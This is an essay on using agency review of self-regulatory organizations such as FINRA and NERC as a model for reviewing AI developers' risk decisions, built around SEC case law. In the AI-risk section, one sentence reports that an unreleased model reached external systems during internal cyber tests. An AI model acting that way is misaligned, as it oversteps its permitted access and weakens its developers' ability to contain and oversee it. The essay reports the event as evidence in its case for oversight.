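# Agency Review of Self-Regulatory Organizations as a Model for Reviewing AI Developers' Risk Decisions

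## Private regulators, their supervising agencies and AI developers' risk decisions

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for an industry, usually with that industry's money and under the supervision of a government agency. Two American examples are the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical rules for the power grid under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Frazier (2026) observed in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that by August 2026, AI companies and lawmakers had rallied behind the idea of a "FINRA for AI".

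A private AI regulator would oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies already decide for themselves whether a new model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep training, without stronger safeguards. An outside reviewer could redo the whole analysis behind such a decision, or check only whether the company's reasons are coherent. Securities regulators have had to choose between these two kinds of review for about ninety years, and electricity regulators for about twenty.

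### The tiers of review

Both industries have four tiers. At the bottom, a regulated firm makes the first decision, such as which customers a brokerage will offer a risky product or how far a power company will cut back the trees under a line. The SRO writes the rules for such decisions, inspects the firms and punishes violations. The supervising agency, the SEC or FERC, reviews what the SRO does. A federal court of appeals is the top tier.

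An SRO initiates rules and must file them with the agency, whereas a punishment begins with something a firm or one of its employees did. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that in finance the accused can appeal first within the SRO, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. On the grid, section 215 of the Federal Power Act (U.S. Code, *Title 16—Conservation*) requires NERC to file each penalty with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect before the 31st day after that filing. FERC can affirm the penalty, change it or set it aside.

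The last step, review by a court of appeals, is narrow. Anyone harmed by a final SEC order has sixty days to petition the court, according to the statute's text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 78y*. The court works from the record that the SEC compiled. According to the plain-language summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, Commerce and Trade*, the court will not normally hear an objection that nobody raised before the SEC, and the petition does not by itself suspend the order. A party that wants to argue the facts in full therefore has to do so before the case reaches the court.

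### FINRA

FINRA is a not-for-profit membership organization and, according to its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026), "not part of the government". It oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people those firms have registered to work in the securities business. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), its operating revenue was $1.66 billion in 2025, after $150 million in rebates to members. About 60% of that came from regulatory fees, 23% from charges for services such as registrations and qualification exams, and 17% from contract work, much of it for stock exchanges. FINRA receives no taxpayer funding. FINRA says its board has 22 seats, with eleven for public members, who may have no material business relationship with a broker-dealer or an SRO, ten for the industry and one for the chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and the board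 appoints the others.

FINRA gets its legal power from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and its later amendments. It also has practical power because most broker-dealers cannot do business without belonging to it, so expulsion, as Frazier notes, may amount to exclusion from the securities industry. In 2025, FINRA expelled one firm, barred 187 individuals and suspended 235.

The SEC's 2004 review, *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation*, traces self-regulation by brokers to an agreement among New York brokers in 1792. After the crash of 1929 and hearings that exposed the New York Stock Exchange's failures to investigate market manipulation, Congress passed the 1934 Act, which required exchanges to register with the SEC and serve as SROs. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the arrangement to dealers who traded off the exchanges and led to the National Association of Securities Dealers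 (NASD), which later became FINRA.

Congress chose self-regulation for securities dealers largely because of cost. It expected that direct federal policing of every dealer would require more SEC branch offices, much more public money and a "minute, detailed, and rigid regulation" of business conduct. It also wanted people who understood trading to be involved in the rulemaking. Self-regulation created a conflict of interest that the SEC calls inherent, because the same organization polices its members and serves their commercial interests.

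William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, thought the government should "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it. An SEC study conducted from 1961 to 1963 concluded that SROs naturally tend to protect their members and that their regulatory work falters without vigilant oversight. In its 1975 amendments, Congress moved away from Douglas's approach by making more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary actions subject to SEC approval or review, and by giving the agency more power to alter SRO rules and write its own.

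Frazier, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls this the "federalization" of self-regulation and expects the same to happen to a single AI regulator built on this pattern. In 2004 the SEC described the same history more favorably, saying that Congress had criticized and modified the system but never dismantled it. The two accounts are compatible, because the SROs kept their daily work while the agency gained the final say over more and more of it.

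### NERC

NERC is the single "Electric Reliability Organization" that section 215 allows FERC to certify for the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it stable. Congress added in a note to the U.S. Code that this organization is not a department, agency or instrumentality of the United States. Every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system must follow its rules, whether or not they join. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, report that 1,200 to 1,400 companies and public bodies are usually registered, though the number recently jumped above 1,800 as FERC pushed owners of wind and solar plants to register. Both authors are lawyers at FERC, so they write from the supervising agency's perspective.

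NERC gets its money from charges that it must allocate equitably among end users of electricity, and FERC approves its budget every year. NERC has an independent board of trustees. The statute requires NERC to be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the grid, while giving those companies and other stakeholders fair representation in choosing its directors.

Industry has its main influence earlier, during drafting. A team with technical expertise writes each of NERC's binding rules, called reliability standards, and ten stakeholder groups then vote on the draft. A standard that wins a supermajority goes to the trustees and then to FERC, which must approve it before it becomes mandatory, as FERC explains. Six regional entities do most of the inspecting and enforcing on NERC's behalf. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, although the highest are for egregious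 cases such as violations that cause cascading blackouts.

For most of its history, NERC had no enforcement power. Utilities set up its predecessor in 1968, after the northeastern blackout of 1965, and compliance with its criteria depended on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. By the late 1990s the electricity industry was opening to competition, and expert panels at NERC and the Department of Energy both concluded that voluntary rules were no longer enough. NERC redesigned itself, borrowing heavily from the SEC's model of supervised SROs, and then led the drafting of a law that would let it enforce its rules. Several bills included that language, but none passed.

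On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in eight states and parts of Canada, at a cost of about $10 billion. Investigators found that violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly. Congress put NERC's text into the Energy Policy Act of 2005 almost word for word, First and Faugust report, and FERC certified NERC the following year. The grid system is therefore a deliberate copy of the securities system, so it is useful evidence of how well the design works in another industry. It is less useful as evidence of what Congress would have designed on its own, because NERC, the future regulator, had led the drafting.

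### Standards of review

A higher tier's power over a lower tier's decision depends on the standard of review. This is the question the reviewer asks about the decision, and it sets how much the reviewer defers to it. A hypothetical case shows how much the standard can affect the outcome.

Suppose a private association licenses ferries and limits one to 100 passengers, and the ferry's owner appeals. The association's engineer tested the hull and found that it could crack in two-meter waves. Two engineers hired by the owner tested the same hull and found it sound. The ferry operates only in a harbor where waves seldom reach one meter, and the association's written decision doesn't mention the harbor.

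Under *de novo* review the reviewer decides the matter afresh and owes the association no deference. She reads all three reports, finds the owner's two engineers more convincing and lifts the limit. (She could equally have found the hull worse than the association thought and cut the limit to fifty. Fresh review does not always help the party that asks for it.)

Under the substantial-evidence standard, she asks only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence for the association's factual finding. One competent engineer's test is enough. Even if she thinks the other two have the better case, the finding about the hull stands, and so does the limit based on it.

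Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the reviewer checks whether the association considered the relevant factors and whether its reasons fit the evidence. Lawyers call the demanding form of this test hard-look review. Here the association based its passenger limit on two-meter waves without asking whether the ferry would ever meet any, so the reviewer sends the decision back for further work (a remand). The association might impose the same limit again with a better explanation, so the owner has won the argument and gained time but may still not be allowed to carry the extra passengers.

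The second and third tests can apply to a single decision, one to its facts and the other to its logic. Both also demand much less of the reviewer than starting again. She has to read the record critically, whereas *de novo* review of a hull requires expertise in hulls.

Courts review the SEC's factual findings under the substantial-evidence test, which the Supreme Court has also applied to the agency's valuations. In a 1949 case about how much a company's preferred stockholders should receive under an SEC-approved plan, the Supreme Court restored the SEC's answer after a district court had substituted its own. According to legal publisher Justia's summary of the case, valuations that rest on "expert judgment, discretion and prediction" were not open to re-examination if substantial evidence supported them and the SEC had made them lawfully. The Court was deferring to a public agency, and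 nothing in the ruling gives a private company's forecasts about its own product the same standing. An AI company might still favor the precedent, because a forecast of what a model could do in the wrong hands is also expert prediction.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts now decide for themselves what statutes mean, though they still review an agency's factual findings deferentially.

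Congress also set a special rule for the grid, requiring FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise on the content of a standard. FERC and NERC later had to work out what "due weight" meant in practice.

### Risk determinations at AI developers

A risk determination is a frontier developer's decision about whether a model crosses a risk threshold or whether its safeguards suffice. The thresholds come from the developer's own safety framework, a published policy that sets out the safeguards required at each level of danger. Anthropic published an early framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

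Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI decides internally what safeguards a model needs. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches the "High" threshold may not go into use until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize its risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold must also meet this condition during development.

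OpenAI announced a determination of this kind on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments of a forthcoming model named Astra, the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This was a judgment about how much doubt the evidence left, not a finding that Astra had those capabilities, and OpenAI then had to decide what to do about the doubt. The test scores behind such a judgment are facts, and a reviewer could ask whether substantial evidence supports them. Deciding whether a risk is "sufficiently" small is more like the ferry association's choice of 100 passengers than like its finding about the hull.

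Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened safeguards. An unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was also preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI may have had good reasons to rewrite it, but a brokerage that came close to breaking a FINRA rule could not amend the rule. OpenAI sets the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it, while securities law divides these two jobs between the SRO and the firm.

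Anthropic has moved partway toward a second tier. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, provides for periodic Risk Reports and external review of them, with sections on selecting reviewers and on their access. Anthropic reported that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that elects members of the company's board, has been able to request such a review, and that it approves the choice of reviewers. However, the reviewers' role comes from Anthropic's own policy, which the company can revise.

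Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks, and California now requires large developers to publish one and follow it, so Thomas goes a little too far in describing them all as purely voluntary. But no American SRO or agency has the job of approving developers' risk determinations.

An AI developer's risk determination could be treated like a brokerage's judgment that a product suits a customer, which would put it at the bottom tier, where an examiner could look at it afresh. It could instead be treated like one of NERC's technical standards and given some weight because the developers know the system better than their supervisors do. Thomas argues that much of what an evaluator needs to know about a frontier model is proprietary, or is tacit knowledge that only insiders have, which favors deference. He also argues that competition keeps pushing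 the companies to give up safety at the margin, and a reviewer who believes that has reason to defer very little.

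## How the SEC reviews proposed rules: the clearing house capital plan

FINRA, the stock exchanges and the clearing houses that settle trades are all SROs, and most changes to their rules need the SEC's approval. The test under Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act is whether a proposed rule is "consistent with" the Act. A dispute from 2015 to 2019 over the finances of one clearing house, the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC), showed how closely the SEC must examine a proposed rule before approving it.

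### From filing to decision

The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires an SRO to file the text of a proposed rule change with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC normally has seven business days to reject a filing that does not meet its form requirements, or up to 21 days if the filing is unusually long and either complex or novel. The SEC then publishes a notice as soon as practicable and invites comments from anyone interested.

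The deadlines run from publication of the notice, not from filing, so the SEC could gain time by publishing late. Congress limited this by requiring the SEC to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal, within 15 days after the SRO posts it on its own website. If the SEC misses that date, the deadlines run from the website posting.

| Days after publication | What the SEC must do |
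|---|---|
| 30 | Wait at least this long before approving, unless it finds good cause to go faster |
| 45 | Approve, disapprove or open proceedings on whether to disapprove |
| 90 | Do the same, if it has extended the first deadline |
| 180 | Issue a final order, if it opened proceedings |
| 240 | Issue that order, if it has extended the second deadline |

The SEC must publish its reasons or get the SRO's consent for either extension. If it opens proceedings, it must tell the SRO what grounds for disapproval it is considering and offer a hearing. If it misses a deadline, the rule counts as approved.

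The SEC "shall approve" a rule that it finds consistent with the Act and the regulations under it. It "shall disapprove" a rule if it does not make that finding, so it does not have to prove that the rule is inconsistent. After Congress amended section 19(b) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC's *Rules of Practice* (2011) set procedures for contested filings and put the burden of showing consistency on the SRO. The SEC must therefore disapprove a rule if it reviews it and remains unconvinced, even though the rule would have been approved if the SEC had done nothing.

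Some rules, including interpretations of existing rules, fee changes and matters of internal administration, take effect as soon as the SRO files them. The SEC has 60 days from the filing to suspend such a change, and must then open proceedings to approve or disapprove it. The SRO cannot challenge the suspension in court. The SEC (2021) suspended new fees at several exchanges because it wanted time for more analysis. The exchanges had argued that competition kept the fees within the law.

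Section 19(c) also allows the SEC to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules on its own initiative. The SEC must publish the new text and its reasons, hear oral and written argument, and explain its conclusions on any disputed facts. The amended rule counts as the SRO's, not the SEC's. FERC has no equivalent power to rewrite NERC's standards. Congress excluded clearing agencies from section 19(c), so the SEC could approve or reject OCC's plan but could not use this section to amend it.

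### An ordinary approval: FINRA's day-trading rule

FINRA's recent change to its margin rule, which governs trading with money borrowed from a broker, went through the usual process. The old rule required a minimum of $25,000 in the accounts of "pattern day traders", customers who bought and sold the same security within a day at least four times in five business days. FINRA proposed to drop the category and the minimum, and instead require every margin customer to hold enough equity to cover the positions they take during the day. Brokers could monitor accounts in real time and block trades that would leave an account without enough equity, or do a single calculation at the end of the day.

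FINRA filed the proposal on December 29, 2025, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on January 14. Two weeks later the SEC extended its deadline from 45 days to 90. Most commenters, many of them individual investors, supported the change. The North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators, objected. It was open to targeted revisions but argued that FINRA had not justified a wholesale change, that social media promoters were encouraging speculation, and that FINRA should collect more empirical evidence.

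FINRA answered the comments in March and adjusted its timetable in early April. The SEC approved the rule on April 14, which was day 90 and 106 days after the filing. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026), the SEC agreed with FINRA that the old requirements were outdated. It thought the new ones would work because the new calculation builds on existing margin requirements, which would prevent brokers from competing for customers by setting weaker standards. The new rule would also cover options that customers trade on the day they expire, a risk the old rule missed. The rule took effect on June 4, 2026, and FINRA gave brokers that needed more time until October 20, 2027.

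FINRA (2026) said the change would give customers more freedom to take part in the markets. The state regulators could not veto it, and the SEC did not have to show that their narrower revisions would have been worse.

A count of formal disapprovals would understate the SEC's influence, because an SRO can amend or withdraw a filing before the agency rules on it. FINRA amended this filing twelve days before the decision. OCC withdrew a proposed fee increase in August 2018, while the SEC was reconsidering OCC's capital plan.

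### OCC's capital plan

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays what is owed if one of them fails to. The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) is the only clearing house for options listed on US exchanges, and in 2012 federal regulators designated it as systemically important. When the dispute began, twelve exchanges cleared their options trades through OCC, but only five of them owned it, in equal shares. OCC's clearing members, the firms that settle trades through it, paid fees that covered the year's expected costs plus a buffer, and OCC refunded whatever it did not need.

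In 2014 OCC decided that its capital of $25 million was too small to absorb losses from business, operational and pension risks. Separate funds worth billions of dollars cover the risk that a trading party defaults. OCC wanted another $222 million immediately, to reach a target of $247 million, and access to $117 million more in an emergency. The target combined six months of operating expenses with a $130 million cushion based on OCC's own modeling of plausible losses. OCC, a private body, was estimating how large its losses could be and how much protection would be enough, so the case is closer to an AI developer's risk determination than most securities disputes are.

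The five owners contributed $150 million and promised the emergency money (SEC, 2019). In return, they would receive about half of OCC's unused fees as dividends. The clearing members, who had been getting all of those fees back, would get the other half. OCC would also cut the buffer in its fees from 31% to 25%, which let it describe the plan as a fee reduction.

A simplified calculation shows why its customers might disagree. Suppose OCC expects costs of $75 million and the forecast turns out to be exact. With a buffer equal to 31% of revenue, it collects about $109 million and refunds $34 million, so the members end up paying $75 million. With a 25% buffer it collects $100 million but refunds only $12.5 million, and the members end up paying $87.5 million. The upfront charge has fallen and the final cost has risen. (The example ignores taxes and any money that OCC keeps to rebuild its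 capital.)

The plan also favored the owners after a crisis. If OCC drew on the emergency money and failed to repay it within 24 months, refunds would end permanently, but dividends could resume once OCC had repaid the money and rebuilt its capital.

Two exchanges without a stake, Miami International Securities Exchange and BOX Options Exchange, challenged the plan together with a clearing member and a trading firm, Susquehanna International Group. They argued that the dividends were a windfall that would help the owners compete against them, and that OCC was turning from a utility into a profit-seeking monopoly. They also complained about not being notified while OCC was developing the plan. OCC's bylaws promised exchanges without a stake prompt notice of information that its executive chairman considered competitively significant.

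OCC filed the plan in January 2015. SEC staff approved it on March 6, 35 days after publication and before the first deadline. The objectors appealed to the commissioners, who took eleven months and approved the plan again in February 2016, after what the SEC described as *de novo* review. The objectors then went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined to halt the plan while it considered the case.

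### Why the court sent the plan back

The court ruled against the SEC in August 2017. In *Susquehanna International Group, LLP, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Chief Judge Garland (2017) concluded that the SEC had not made the findings that the Act requires. The agency had written that the plan was consistent with the Act, but had taken OCC's word for the reasons. Garland therefore did not decide whether the dividends were too high or the plan unfair.

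The central example was the size of the dividend. The SEC had called it reasonable because OCC's board, with help from independent outside financial experts, had determined that it was. But the SEC did not appear to have identified the experts or seen their analysis, and at oral argument its lawyer disclaimed any reliance on their work. The agency fell back on OCC's process, pointing to arm's-length negotiations between directors who represented the owners and those who represented the clearing members, and to the board supermajority that then voted for the plan.

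Garland found the process itself weak. The owners could veto certain proposals, which gave them an advantage in bargaining. Only four of the nine directors representing clearing members had voted for the plan, and the exchanges without a stake in OCC had no seats on the board. His more basic objection was that the features the SEC praised were little more than OCC's ordinary governance, so if they justified this plan, they would justify nearly any plan OCC proposed.

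The SEC also argued that the plan's formula guaranteed a reasonable dividend, since it fixed both the fee buffer and the share of unused fees that went to the owners. This argument was circular, because a fixed share produces a reasonable dividend only if the share itself is reasonable, and the SEC had not explained why half was the right amount.

Garland found the same fault elsewhere in the approval:

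- The SEC accepted the $247 million target because OCC said it had used a "methodical and reasoned approach". There was no sign that the agency knew who the outside consultant was or what analysis the consultant had done.
- It concluded that customers would benefit from lower upfront fees without accounting for the smaller refunds. Its only support was OCC's statement that clearing members "possibly" kept a significant portion of refunds instead of passing them on.
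- It misdescribed what would happen to dividends after a crisis, as its lawyer conceded, and gave no answer to the objection that the plan treated members and owners differently.
- It accepted OCC's assurance that it had followed its bylaws, although that was one of the points in dispute.

The court said the SEC should have "critically reviewed OCC's analysis or performed its own". This was a fairly modest requirement, because the SEC did not have to build its own model of OCC's losses. The SEC could have obtained the consultants' work, tested the assumptions and answered the objections. An agency that approved an AI developer's safeguards because unnamed experts had endorsed them would have the same problem, at least if its statute required it to make its own finding. The court relied heavily on that requirement in the SEC's statute, and an agency that only had to confirm that a developer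 had followed its own procedures might have to do much less.

The court returned the plan to the SEC without canceling the approval, because the objectors themselves had called unwinding the plan a "logistical nightmare" and the SEC might still approve it after a proper review. The SEC and OCC had also assured the judges that they could unwind it later. OCC therefore kept operating under a plan that no public body had adequately examined.

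Two days after the decision, the law firm Davis Polk warned clients in *D.C. Circuit Raises the Bar on SEC Review of SRO Rule Filings* (2017) that the ruling could materially slow approvals and encourage more challenges. But the SEC finished reviewing FINRA's margin rule filing in under four months, even with a public objection to answer, though this is only one example.

### The disapproval

The second review lasted eighteen months and was much more thorough. OCC gave the SEC its consultants' materials, which were mostly slide presentations without explanations of the key assumptions. Much of this material was confidential, but the objectors signed an agreement that let them see it and respond. Both sides then hired experts to argue about what return the owners deserved.

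OCC's expert, from the consulting firm AlixPartners, estimated that the owners' expected dividends were worth between $128.6 million and $137.8 million in 2015, less than the $150 million they had put in. By that estimate, the owners were not getting a windfall. The SEC found that he had taken his dividend forecasts from an earlier presentation by the bank Barclays without explaining their basis. He compared OCC to private equity investments, which typically aim for returns of about 22%, but also described it as having low growth prospects. The SEC could not reproduce his figure of 14% for OCC's cost of equity, the return shareholders would require, because he had left out one of the inputs.

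The objectors' expert, Peter Easton of the University of Notre Dame, thought a return of about 5% was reasonable because the investment carried little risk. The SEC didn't accept this either, because he had compared the owners' common stock with preferred stock and debt, whose holders get paid first and so take less risk.

Dividends had also begun to diverge from the forecasts. Barclays had predicted about $25 million in each of the first three years. OCC paid $19.7 million for 2015, $25.6 million for 2016 and $32.5 million for 2017. The total was close to the prediction, but the payments were rising steeply, and the 2017 payment alone equaled almost 22% of the owners' original contribution. OCC's expert defended the forecast as a judgment made in 2014. The SEC replied that it had to assess the plan itself, including its effects since 2015, and not just whether the board had been reasonable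 at the time.

On February 13, 2019, the SEC disapproved the plan because it lacked the information to conclude that the dividends were reasonable or that the plan placed no improper burden on competition. It also could not tell whether OCC had obeyed its bylaws. The executive chairman had sworn that he "never considered" the plan competitively significant, which could mean that he had weighed the question and decided the plan was not significant, or that he had never thought about it. OCC produced no records from that period to show which he meant. OCC argued that any breach was harmless because the objectors had since had years to comment, but the SEC distinguished commenting on a finished plan from influencing one that the board was still drafting.

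The SEC never calculated the right dividend or found that the plan violated the Act. OCC lost because it had the burden of proof and did not meet it. This made the second review manageable for the SEC, which only had to find the gaps in two expert reports. But the disapproval immediately put OCC out of compliance with a separate SEC regulation that required it to hold enough capital and maintain a plan for raising more. The SEC told OCC to file a new plan and offered to consider temporary relief. By then the first plan had operated for almost four years.

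### How far a court defers to the SEC

The D.C. Circuit had overturned an SEC approval for a related reason seven years before the OCC decision. In 2006 the exchange NYSE Arca proposed to charge for data it had been giving away: a list of orders waiting at prices worse than the current best. A broker would pay $750 a month for the feed, plus up to $30 for each professional user's device. The SEC approved the fees in 2008 in a 114-page order. The agency reasoned that an exchange facing significant competition would have to keep its prices fair, so it did not need to examine what the data cost to produce.

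In *NetCoalition v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Henderson (2010) accepted this method but found the SEC's evidence inadequate. Her approval of the method relied on *Chevron* deference, so it might not survive today, but her ruling on the evidence does not depend on *Chevron*. The SEC had cited the exchanges' own statements that competition held their fees down, and she gave little weight to the "self-serving views of the regulated entities". The SEC had also noted that only 19,000 of the 420,000 professionals who bought Nasdaq's basic data paid for the more detailed data. That did not show the exchange lacked power over prices, because the few who needed the detailed data might have had no good substitute. The SEC's lawyer, when asked, could not say how many traders had used NYSE Arca's data while it was free.

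The court canceled the approval this time. That November, NYSE Arca filed for the fee again under the provision that lets fees take effect immediately. The dispute over such fees reached the D.C. Circuit for a third time in *The NASDAQ Stock Market, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2020).

In *NetCoalition* the SEC did a long analysis based on little evidence, whereas in the OCC case it did hardly any analysis of its own. The judges applied the same deferential tests in both cases, and Henderson acknowledged that courts give agencies great deference on highly technical questions. But courts defer to the agency's own analysis. If the SEC could defer to OCC in the same way, the judges would be deferring to an analysis that no public official had checked.

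Section 19(b) also has no equivalent of the "due weight" that FERC must give to NERC's technical expertise. The SEC may find an SRO's reasoning persuasive, and it often has to start from the SRO's data, but the statute gives it no reason to resolve doubts in the SRO's favor. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit had already faulted the SEC for deferring to a clearing agency's "business judgment" on an issue that the Act governed.

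### A minimum standard or the best rule

"Consistent with" the Act is mostly a minimum standard. The SEC must approve a rule that meets the Act's requirements even if the commissioners can think of a better one. In 2019 it agreed with OCC that the size of the dividends mattered only to the extent that it affected whether the plan was consistent with the Act. Susquehanna had offered in 2017 to supply the $150 million at three percentage points above LIBOR, then a standard benchmark for interest rates, and a year later it lowered its proposed rate to the federal funds rate. The SEC recorded the offers but did not cite the availability of cheaper funding as a reason to disapprove the plan.

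However, some of the Act's requirements do call for comparing a proposal with its alternatives. A clearing agency's rules may not impose a burden on competition that is "not necessary or appropriate" to the purposes of the Act. It is hard to judge whether a burden is necessary without considering what else OCC could have done, so a cheaper offer is relevant evidence even though OCC had no duty to take the cheapest. Other requirements are very broad. Rules must protect "investors and the public interest", and a commissioner who simply dislikes a proposal can often express that as a doubt about whether it does. Because the SRO has to overcome such doubts, the SEC can make the minimum fairly high when it wants to.

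The SEC cannot use section 19(b) to substitute a rule of its own. It can change the rules of FINRA or a stock exchange under section 19(c), but it has to publish its preferred text and justify it. For clearing agencies, it can issue general regulations, such as the one that required OCC to hold more capital, but OCC still had to write the next plan.

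## How the SEC reviews FINRA discipline: the case of John Saad

Under section 19(b), the SEC can only approve or reject the text of a rule that an SRO proposes, but in a disciplinary case it finds the facts for itself and can reduce the penalty. John Saad was a regional director at an insurance company in Atlanta. In 2008 a FINRA panel barred him for life from working for any FINRA firm because of $1,144 in false expense claims. His case went to the SEC and the D.C. Circuit three times each, and it ended in 2020 with the bar unchanged.

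### From the hearing panel to the courts

FINRA's enforcement staff begin a case by filing a complaint. According to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*, a panel of three then hears the evidence. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs the panel, and the other two members are mostly people who work or used to work in the industry. The panel decides whether the accused broke the rules and, if so, consults FINRA's Sanction Guidelines to choose a penalty.

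Either side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council (NAC), FINRA's internal appeals body, and FINRA does not enforce the penalty during that appeal. The NAC's decision becomes final unless FINRA's board chooses to review it.

The NAC can make a penalty lighter or heavier. In 2005 a panel barred Morton Erenstein, a broker who had been slow to hand over his tax records. The panel had wrongly recorded that the enforcement staff asked for a bar, when they had asked for a one-year suspension. It corrected the mistake but kept the bar, and the NAC then reduced the penalty to a one-year suspension, as the Eleventh Circuit's *Morton Bruce Erenstein v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2008) recounts.

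Carl Birkelbach's penalty, by contrast, increased when he appealed. A panel had suspended him for six months from two supervisory roles because he failed to control a broker who made over a million dollars in commissions from one customer's account. The NAC instead barred him for life in every role. The SEC upheld the bar, as did the Seventh Circuit in *Carl M. Birkelbach v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2014).

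The courts of appeals accept the SEC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, and overturn its choice of sanction only for an abuse of discretion. The SEC is therefore the last body to decide what happened, and the only one outside FINRA to do so.

### What section 19(e) makes the SEC decide

Under section 19(d), an SRO must promptly notify the SEC of any final disciplinary sanction. The sanctioned person then has thirty days to ask the SEC for review, and the SEC can also review a case on its own initiative. The sanction normally applies in the meantime unless the SEC suspends it.

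Section 19(e) sets out what the SEC must decide:

- Did the person do what the SRO found?
- Did that conduct break the particular laws or rules that the SRO cited?
- Are those rules consistent with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act, and did the SRO apply them consistently with those purposes?
- Is the sanction "excessive or oppressive", or does it burden competition more than the Act's purposes require?

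If the SEC cannot answer yes to each of the first three questions, it must set the sanction aside and may send the case back to the SRO. If the sanction fails the fourth test, the SEC may cancel or reduce it. Section 19(e) does not let the SEC increase a sanction. If the SEC thought FINRA had been too lenient, it could seek a suspension or bar under section 19(h), but it would have to prove a willful violation in its own proceeding.

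Courts describe this as *de novo* review. The SEC makes its own findings by a preponderance of the evidence, so it can uphold FINRA's version of events only if it thinks that version is more likely true than not. Suppose a reasonable person could believe either FINRA's or a broker's account of a conversation, but the broker's seems slightly more likely. The SEC would have to reject FINRA's finding, whereas a court applying the substantial-evidence test would let it stand.

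However, the SEC does not have to hear the witnesses again. Its hearing can consist entirely of reading the SRO's record and written arguments about it, so the SEC gives weight to the hearing panel's view of who was telling the truth.

The SEC (2020) applied this approach to Newport Coast Securities, a brokerage that FINRA had expelled because its brokers traded far too often in customers' accounts. The panel had sat for 19 days, heard more than 30 witnesses, and believed the customers but not the two brokers who testified. The SEC gave that judgment "considerable deference", which helped to establish that the brokers controlled the accounts. Calculations of how often the brokers replaced the equivalent of a customer's whole portfolio showed that the trading was excessive. Six times a year is generally too much, and the lowest rate in these accounts was eleven. The firm had stopped contesting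 the violations by then, but the SEC checked them anyway because section 19(e) required it to make the findings.

Section 19(f) provides a narrower test for cases in which an SRO refuses someone membership, bars a person from joining a member firm or limits access to its services. The SEC asks whether the specific grounds for the exclusion "exist in fact", whether the exclusion follows the SRO's rules, and whether both the rules and the way the SRO applied them are consistent with the Act. If all these conditions are met and the exclusion does not burden competition unnecessarily, the SEC must dismiss the appeal. Otherwise it must order the SRO to lift the exclusion. The SEC cannot shorten an exclusion under section 19(f) because it seems too harsh, since the "excessive or oppressive" test appears only in section 19(e).

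### The false expense claims

FINRA filed its complaint against Saad in September 2007. Eight rulings followed.

| Decision | Body | Months since the previous step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Hearing panel | 11 | Lifetime bar |
| October 2009 | NAC | 14 | Bar affirmed |
| May 2010 | SEC | 8 | Bar sustained |
| June 2013 | D.C. Circuit | 37 | Remand over mitigating factors |
| October 2015 | SEC, after a second NAC decision | 28 | Bar sustained |
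| October 2017 | D.C. Circuit | 24 | Mitigation settled; remand over punishment |
| August 2019 | SEC | 22 | Bar sustained |
| November 2020 | D.C. Circuit | 14 | Saad's petition denied |

In July 2006, Saad was on his way to the airport when he learned that his business trip to Memphis had been canceled. His sales had fallen, and his employer, Penn Mutual, had warned him about them the month before. He had almost stopped traveling for work, although travel was a large part of his job. One of his one-year-old twins was also frequently in the hospital. Instead of going to the office, Saad spent two nights in an Atlanta hotel, then claimed the cost of a flight and a hotel in Memphis. He supported the claim with receipts he had forged with company logos copied from the internet.

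He also claimed $392.19 for a phone, supposedly to replace his own, but he had bought it for an insurance agent at another firm whom he hoped to recruit.

Saad had attached one genuine receipt to the travel claim, for four drinks at an Atlanta hotel on a day when he was supposed to be in Memphis. When the office administrator asked about it, he took it back and threw it away. The administrator retrieved it from the trash and sent it to the home office, and Penn Mutual fired Saad in September 2006. About two months later, investigators from FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, contacted him. He told them the expenses were for a trip he had not yet taken, and later told them he did not know who had received the phone.

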